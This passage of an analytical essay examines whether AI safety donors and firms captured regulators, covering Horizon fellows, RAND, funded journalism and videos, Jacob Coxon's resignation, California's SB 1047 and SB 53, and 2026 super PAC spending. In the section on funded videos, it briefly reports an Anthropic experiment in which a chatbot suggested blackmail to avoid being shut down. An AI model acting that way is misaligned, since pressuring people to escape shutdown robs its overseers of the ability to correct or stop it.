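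Levine also denied that licences would help OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that the rules would impose costs on them that smaller developers would escape. Whether smaller developers would escape those costs depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and what they do about open-weight models. A better reply to the claim that Open Philanthropy was promoting licences for Anthropic's benefit is that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners".

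Horizon has since grown and now places fellows with both parties. By late 2025 it had put nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, counts more than 50 placements across government and think tanks, and reports that everyone who finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service.

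Zwetsloot had said that Horizon needed to raise money from a wide range of donors, and it does have donors besides Moskovitz, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. But Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes, but it would struggle to replace a donor as large as Good Ventures.

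Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that other groups also pay for fellows, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia have helped pay for the association's congressional AI fellows. By Stretton's test, this is the more direct conflict of interest, because those companies sell the products that Congress might regulate. Any objection on principle to Horizon's fellows should apply at least as strongly to these. In both programmes the donors' money goes through a nonprofit, and knowing who funds a fellow's salary doesn't show what the fellow tells a senator.

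### Whether the money changed any law

Bordelon and the Washington Examiner found fellows close to AI bills, but neither identified a provision that a fellow had written or changed. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow and that the senator made the decisions. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. This would help American AI developers at some cost to Nvidia. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

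Having a fellow in a senator's office is weak evidence of influence, because senators who already plan to write AI laws have the most reason to ask for a fellow. A fair test would compare offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one but did not get one. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

The case of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government, is better documented. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. That September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. A RAND spokesperson told Bordelon that no funder could influence its findings and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic.

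On April 19, 2023, almost a month before Altman's hearing, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked this because the proposal was unfinished. Matheny later recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. Congress therefore heard about licensing from RAND, which had safety funding, as well as from OpenAI, but it never passed a licensing law.

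RAND may have had more success with the White House. In October 2023, Matheny, its chief executive, told colleagues at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. He had reason to exaggerate to his own staff, but his claim is more specific than anything known about the fellows' influence.

The clearest link between donors and a bill involves ControlAI, a British nonprofit campaign group that wrote a bill to ban superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom and was consulted on one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in the United States. Ji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, takes this from reports in TIME and Wired. Ji first wrote that ControlAI had drafted both bills and later corrected the article, but the headline still overstates the group's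 role in the American bill.

Ji adds that ControlAI's only publicly named funder is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, but a ban on superintelligence would stop the company's most ambitious work, so he was funding support for a law that would work against his own investment. The American bill might still help closed developers, because it would cover any model that someone could easily modify to gain the forbidden abilities, and a developer that releases its weights can't prevent such changes.

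### Grants to journalists and video creators

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, reports that the average grant is more than $7,600 per article and the largest is $20,000. For comparison, a typical Horizon fellow earns more than $7,600 a month. Tarbell also places journalists in newsrooms for up to two years and pays their salaries. They have worked at newsrooms including Bloomberg, NBC News, the Guardian, TIME and the Los Angeles Times. A significant part of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving.

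Dossier says that under Tarbell's rules, donors have no say in the journalism, an independent panel scores applications, staff do not see stories before publication, and each story discloses the grant. Dossier's best objection is that Tarbell can still influence coverage by choosing which stories to pay for. Tarbell's staff make the final choice when the judges disagree, and its guidance encourages pitches about dangerous capabilities and companies' safety pledges.

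This version of the selection claim is reasonable, because a newsroom with one AI reporter will cover fewer hiring algorithms if a grant pays for that reporter to investigate dangerous capabilities. However, a story about whether Anthropic has kept its safety promises could embarrass the company that Dossier thinks the grants protect. Dossier also complains that readers cannot know who funded a story, although its article opens by quoting the disclosure line. It names no story that the money made inaccurate.

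Donors began paying for online videos more recently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade trying to persuade elite institutions. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public still ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

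ControlAI pays established creators because their videos reach far more people than its own. The videos on its YouTube channel from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total by the time of the Inquirer's report. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as extinction or automation at work.

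A video view does not mean that the viewer changed their mind, and the money did not change Green's. He told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and pointed to unsponsored interviews he had done with people on several sides.

Frightening videos can also bring creators advertising money and fame, whether or not a donor funds them. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

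### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

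Coxon did not reveal any misconduct. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but expected that pressure would make companies cut corners. He rejects the label "whistleblower". In *Follow the Power*, the newsletter writer amuse fairly objects that journalists treated a forecast as a disclosure. Readers could not check Coxon's warning the way they could check a leaked document, so his interests and honesty mattered more.

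The Wall Street Journal published the news 18 minutes before Coxon did, which suggests somebody had briefed the paper. According to amuse, three safety advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the warning 83 minutes after it appeared. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company did not yet have a plan.

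In a Townhall column, Erick Erickson presents these events as a campaign for regulatory capture. He admits that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column. Several of its claims are wrong or mean less than he suggests.

| Claim in the column | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first funding round | Anthropic named Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as a participant |
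| The first three people to share the thread run groups that Tallinn's fund supports | Kokotajlo leads his group, but Calvin is Encode AI's general counsel; the fund's grants to both groups are real |
| Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy | Longterm Wiki puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2014 at $336 million, including research |
| 76% of a sample of accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign | Most users of X live outside the United States, and Coxon is British |

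Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. For Wildeford's group, the AI Policy Network, amuse cites a $1.635 million grant to a recipient with a different name, the AI Policy Institute. But amuse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to share the post.

Other critics make similar mistakes. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, which traces donors behind several advocacy groups, says Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he is a co-founder and Max Tegmark chairs it. Critics also report that Coxon took a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) gives the amount as $20,159, based on the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel warns that the recipient records no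 longer seem to be public.

The best evidence of coordination came on September 24, when the publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the arrangement and a September 9 email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that neither Coxon nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires, and that the report does not show he invented his warnings. DEY. has represented Eliezer Yudkowsky, but also Timnit Gebru, a fierce critic of the safety movement.

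On September 9, Bret Baier of Fox News had asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon had replied "Not at all", according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. An email sent the next day does not contradict that narrower denial.

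RedState argues that it does contradict the first denial, and if Pirate Wires is right, Coxon's answer to Baier was at least misleading. A further allegation, which rests on one anonymous source, would also undermine the second denial. According to Pirate Wires' announcement, which SmokingJoe (2026) reposted in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, the source said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares of MIRI in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's news. The firm would then have known that the news was coming.

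Coxon has been open about some of the planning. Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* reports, in German, that he told CNN he had revised the thread several times with a friend and hoped it would go "a bit viral". He also says he asked about ten people to share it. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety.

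None of this is strong evidence of whether he believed what he wrote. He would want millions of people to hear him whether he feared for everyone's life or was taking part in a stunt. A commenter on *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (Althouse, 2026) made the same point from the critics' side, asking why anyone assumes that people in a coordinated campaign must be insincere.

The shares Coxon gave up are better evidence. Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after about four, according to his interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The company was preparing to list its stock at the time. Leaving was a costly signal, an act that a purely self-interested person would avoid because it loses them money or influence. But Coxon also gained influence, with almost 300,000 followers within days and a possible career in advocacy. He kept shares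 in OpenAI, though the ban he suggested would probably have reduced their value.

Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build AGI, calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt" but thinks Coxon joined the companies with an effective altruist's plan to change them from within. Coxon had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, so his concern predated his job. But he spent the next three years making models more capable, and a friend urged him to leave pretraining but could not persuade him. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. It seems more likely that Coxon slowly changed his mind about the danger than that he joined with a plan to change the companies.

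He accused Anthropic of recklessness weeks before it asked the public to buy its shares, which is further evidence against the theory that the company planted him. Tallinn's grants also weaken critics' claim that his money buys protection for his investment, because two groups his fund supports helped spread an attack on a company in which he held a stake worth billions.

The post had an effect in Washington. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Soares's account of a meeting that began with one member of Congress and grew to about six as others came in with questions. He also quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in a week as in the year before, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. But the post cannot have prompted the Sanders bill, which was announced five days earlier by Ji's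 dates. Casar, the bill's other sponsor, had become worried after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Donors' money beside the industry's

Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The table lists this figure alongside some of the donors' spending, including two large grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny founded.

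| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, Horizon's first class | Almost $3 million | 2022 |
| Good Ventures, Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy, RAND | $15.5 million | April and May 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy, CSET | $97 million | Grants in 2019 and 2021 |
| Future of Life Institute, videos and other online content | $1.2 million a year | Planned rate in 2026 |
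| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, federal lobbying | Nearly $69 million | 2022 |

The companies' total covers every subject they lobbied on, including tax and antitrust. If a fifth of it was for AI, they spent about $14 million on AI lobbying, roughly half the amount of Moskovitz and Tuna's money that went to Horizon and RAND in 2023. The donors, though far poorer, could therefore have outspent the largest companies on AI policy in Washington at that time. But much of the RAND money was for biosecurity, and the lobbying figure leaves out advertising, trade associations and corporate gifts to universities and think tanks. The companies and their investors have since put far more into elections.

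The industry also has ties to the press. The Inquirer's report on donor-funded videos includes a notice that the Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. The companies influence which experts speak because they employ so many of them. Founders Pledge says less than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. Mowshowitz argues that developers discourage their staff from discussing extinction in public, which would mean that worried employees have to resign to speak. Hubinger kept his job after agreeing with Coxon, so the discouragement is not absolute. But if Mowshowitz is right, company money suppresses some of the warnings that critics accuse companies of spreading.

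Bordelon's evidence supports the selection claim most strongly for think tanks. CSET received almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, and a young analyst who wanted to study AI in Washington in 2023 had few other places to do so. The evidence that the money enforced a view is weaker. CSET has also published work on present harms, and some Horizon fellows have written against both predictions of catastrophe and burdensome regulation.

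The case that the money silenced dissenters is weaker still. Raji attended the Senate's AI forum, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, another critic Bordelon quoted, had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. If the funding kept competent people out, they were probably younger researchers who never got a post, whereas the critics Bordelon quoted were all established enough for a reporter to contact.

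## California's safety bills and the election spending that followed

If AI safety rules protect the largest developers from competition, those developers should support the rules and smaller rivals should oppose them. Altman's licensing proposal provides no test of this prediction because Congress never voted on it, but two California bills do. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The dispute then moved into the November 2026 congressional elections, where AI investors and an AI developer funded opposing campaigns.

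### What the bills required

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), compares the bill with SB 53. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to secure a model against theft before training it and have a way to shut the whole system down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a catastrophe, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance.

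The bill did not create the kind of licence Altman had requested. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that developers would not need a government agency's permission to train a model.

SB 53 is much weaker. It mostly requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report what they find. The developer decides what the plan contains.

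| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations to train |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, outside audits, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Published safety plan, risk summaries for each new model, incident reports within 15 days |
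| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | Signed in 2025 |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a safety plan.

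A developer that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million still has to report serious incidents. When it releases a model, it must also publish basic facts about it, such as the languages it supports and its intended uses. The cost of complying would be negligible for a start-up that could afford that much computing power.

Wiener's second bill was originally stricter. To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

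### Who supported and opposed them

The table gives the companies' positions on each bill. For SB 53, it uses the positions registered with the Assembly committee in September 2025.

| Party | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | None registered |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | None registered |
| Meta | Opposed | None registered |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Supported |
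| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | None registered |
| Safety groups, including Encode | Sponsored or supported | Sponsored or supported |

Most of the largest developers did the opposite of what the capture theory predicts. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that no Big Tech company had publicly supported SB 1047, though opponents called the bill a ploy by the market leaders. Elon Musk was an exception among the owners of AI companies. According to *Explainer-Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, he said California should pass the bill, which would have covered his company, xAI, if it trained a large enough model.

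In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle the national security questions raised by AI, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It instead supported three federal bills, which it said would back a government safety institute, give researchers access to AI resources and improve education about AI. None of these measures would have imposed a safety duty on OpenAI, although it had asked the Senate for compulsory safety tests the year before.

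The register lists no position from OpenAI on SB 53, but in August 2025 the company wrote to Newsom suggesting that California accept compliance with European or federal standards in place of its own. The final law lets a developer report incidents under a federal standard instead, if the state's emergency office finds that standard at least as strict.

Meta objected mainly to how SB 1047 would affect open-weight models. In the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, a Meta executive complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Because Meta could not recall downloaded copies of its models, these obligations could have helped closed developers, even though OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, opposed the bill.

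The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the fullest case that SB 1047 would entrench large companies. It wrote to Wiener that large companies had "armies of lawyers" to deal with the paperwork, whereas start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It also thought the bill's $100 million threshold would soon apply to start-ups, because several that it had invested in had already raised more than that to train models. But the threshold applied to spending on a single model, and a start-up could spread $100 million across several.

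The firm had a stronger case about start-ups that modify other companies' models, because the bill then set no minimum cost for some modified copies. Later that month, according to Ghaffary (2024), Wiener said the bill would cover only companies that spent over $10 million on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. It also owned part of OpenAI, as did Y Combinator, a start-up investor that campaigned alongside it. If SB 1047 had protected the market leaders, both investors would have gained something through their OpenAI shares, but they had stakes in far more start-ups that the bill could have hurt.

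Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had no such portfolio, also feared that the bill "might protect the Big Tech". Her institute at Stanford received money from Google and IBM, but both companies opposed the bill in some form, so her warning about Big Tech seems unlikely to have been a favour to them.

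In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 singled out large companies, not that it favoured them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it should matter whether a company used a model for something risky. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development.

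Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a group of experts on how to regulate frontier models, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on their report. This time, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group objected that the bill exempted developers with less than $500 million in revenue. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm could build a powerful model. According to The Nation (2024), TechNet's members that year included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta.

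TechNet wanted the rules extended to small companies, as big companies should under the capture theory, but it was opposing the bill and also asked for lower penalties and more time to correct mistakes. Newsom's experts had also criticized thresholds based on a company's size. The trade groups were probably using a good argument to weaken a law they disliked. Their members would have benefited more from no law than from one that start-ups also had to obey.

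### Anthropic's letters

In July 2024, Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. They adopted many of its suggestions, dropping a planned regulatory agency and narrowing the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. On August 21, the day OpenAI sent its letter of opposition, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this and listed several remaining objections.

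In its letter, Anthropic wrote that the burden would be "feasible" for companies like itself, which people who believe in regulatory capture could cite as evidence. But Anthropic also wrote that the bill would largely exempt smaller companies, which makes it a poor way to exclude them. Anthropic also remained a member of TechNet, so its dues helped fund a group that was lobbying against the bill.

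Anthropic endorsed SB 53 with much less hesitation. It told legislators that the bill would legally require practices that it and many other developers already followed. It argued that without such a law, developers might be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete. Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise said that the bill would make voluntary commitments binding and create "a level playing field".

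### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Some critics of SB 1047 looked for financial motives among its nonprofit sponsors, which included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. In July 2024, Pirate Wires pointed out that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. SB 1047 would have made developers test their models and hire auditors, so critics accused Hendrycks of promoting a law that would bring his company customers.

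Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares in Gray Swan, though he stayed on as an unpaid adviser. He said he worked on AI safety out of principle, and challenged the venture capitalists fighting the bill to prove their own motives by selling their AI investments too.

The critics had identified a real conflict of interest. A lawmaker who took advice from Hendrycks needed to know that he owned part of a company that might profit from it. But the conflict is weak evidence that he supported the bill for money. He had organised the extinction statement the year before, and when people objected to the conflict, he gave up his shares and kept supporting the bill. The company was so new that nobody can say how much he lost, and the criticism had given him another reason to give up the shares, which was to protect his reputation. Andreessen Horowitz, with investments in nearly 100 AI developers,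 had a much larger financial interest in the bill and did not take up his challenge.

### David Sacks accuses Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, two weeks after SB 53 became law, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark about Clark's fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Sacks also called the company "left-wing" and accused it of hiring Democratic-aligned staff to lobby for the previous administration's AI policies.

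Clark said he found the attack perplexing because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Dario Amodei responded a week later, pointing out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption and had no reason to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers.

Amodei was right about the law, and Sacks's complaint about start-ups does not apply to it. A start-up founder might still worry about dozens of other state bills, and about what California could add to SB 53 later. That worry would be an argument against regulation by individual states, but it would not be evidence that Anthropic had designed the rules to get rid of competitors or that Clark had exaggerated his fear.

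Sacks was a venture capitalist who kept many of his investments while he advised the president on AI. In November 2025, the New York Times counted 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with some connection to AI. His advice might affect their value, but Sacks denied any conflict of interest. He had sold some of his holdings, and White House ethics waivers allowed him to keep others. A waiver makes this lawful, but his investments are still a reason to check his claims about who gains from regulation. He was right that Anthropic lobbied for the state law.

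### OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, had a more direct conflict with OpenAI. In August 2025, while legislators were still considering the bill, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Calvin said that the company wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and that it had asked about SB 53. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits after they criticised it. One was the Midas Project, a small watchdog that also supported SB 53.

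OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. Jason Kwon, the executive who had signed its letter against SB 1047, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin denied that Musk was behind Encode.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money in its subpoenas, but that hardly explains why it also wanted messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem "great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

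The episode counts against the view that the safety groups were helping OpenAI to capture its regulator. In Yandle's account, the bootleggers and the Baptists want the same law, but OpenAI had opposed one of Encode's bills, tried to soften the next and was now making the group pay lawyers.

### The super PACs

Before the elections, AI developers spent modest sums on federal lobbying. According to federal disclosures for 2024, OpenAI spent $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, while Meta, which also lobbied on many other issues, spent over $24 million. Spending grew when AI investors turned to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates.

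Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the main backers of Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. It wanted a single national policy on AI, so it supported preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws such as SB 53. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections through two groups of its own, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

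Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that its main committee's federal filing showed only $50.3 million. The larger figure covers a network that includes a nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million by the end of 2025, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $12.5 million each. In September 2026, Brockman backed out of a plan to give another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

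In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports stricter rules for AI and passes money to super PACs. The company said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to such rules. By September, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's share was more than 50 times what it had spent on federal lobbying in 2024. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

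Public First Action calls for AI companies to be transparent, but it has hidden some of its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action passed to super PACs came from people it would not name. That money could not have come from Anthropic's first $20 million, because the company had barred any use of that gift to influence federal elections. The named donors included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000.

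Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors on both sides by late September. The Center treats them as one small group buying political influence. That is a fair complaint about money in politics, but it leaves out that a good part of the money paid for attacks on candidates the rest supported.

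Other donors do not clearly belong to either side. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers and unions, began in June 2026 with $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). In October, it started a campaign against candidates from both parties who had AI industry support (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Sacks endorsed Innovation Council Action, a group that promised to spend $100 million on President Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months after the group launched, Transformer found no record that it had spent anything (*What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*).

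Musk spent more than all of them combined. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts his total at over $445 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that he spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. He owns an AI company, but he also has interests in cars, rockets and much else, so his donations are poor evidence of what he wanted from AI policy.

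### The results

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the elections, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The side Anthropic supported was therefore not the underfunded side that its early appeals described. The table lists the races where AI money or AI policy was most prominent. The smaller amounts come partly from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

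| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, House, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| California, House | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| Colorado, House | Public First supported Manny Rutinel | Rutinel won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked committee spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
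| Montana, House | Leading the Future supported Aaron Flint; the Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| California, House | The Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez and supported Angela Gonzalez-Torres | Gonzalez-Torres won |

Bores had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. He was Leading the Future's first major target. His defeat in June may have frightened other legislators, but it is hard to attribute to the industry's money alone, because his supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much.

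Five months later, two legislators who had written other state AI laws, Wiener and Rutinel, won seats in Congress. Rutinel had made his work on Colorado's AI law central to his campaign. They are two of the best-known state legislators to have regulated AI, and their wins undercut any hope Leading the Future had of convincing others that doing so would end their careers.

The groups' overall records are less informative. Public First supported 17 congressional candidates, and ten won. Leading the Future supported 48, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit reported the figures. But Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without it. Republicans also did very badly that night, so the defeats of Graham and Flint may have had little to do with AI.

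In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes how the super PACs changed tactics when they met hostility from voters of both parties. He calculated that the two largest AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future had planned from the start to run advertisements on subjects such as immigration and the economy rather than AI, which suggests that its strategists knew their cause was unpopular.

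The money could still affect legislation. Members of Congress who won primaries with Leading the Future's help may take its calls about preemption, and those who won with Public First's help may take calls from Anthropic's allies. Any influence would appear in votes and amendments after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Whether Anthropic was looking for an advantage

If the California bills had protected leading developers as a group, OpenAI and Google would have benefited in much the same way as Anthropic. All three already had safety policies of the kind the bills required and could afford the lawyers. Yet OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 and did not join Anthropic in supporting SB 53. Their shared interest with Anthropic therefore cannot explain why only Anthropic supported the bills.

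Anthropic may have had an interest of its own. It sells mainly to businesses, and a reputation for caution helps it win customers and recruit researchers who worry about AI. A law requiring every large developer to publish a safety plan adds little work for a company that already publishes one, but more for a competitor that does not. In 2024, Anthropic complained to Newsom that some companies still had no such plan and that others were vague about theirs. It was referring to large companies, so its possible advantage is quite different from the one Sacks described.

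A sincere company would have supported SB 53 for much the same reasons. A factory owner who has paid for a chimney filter may want a law that makes every factory install one, either because he cares about the air or because his competitors are undercutting him. Anthropic's phrase about a level playing field is consistent with either motive.

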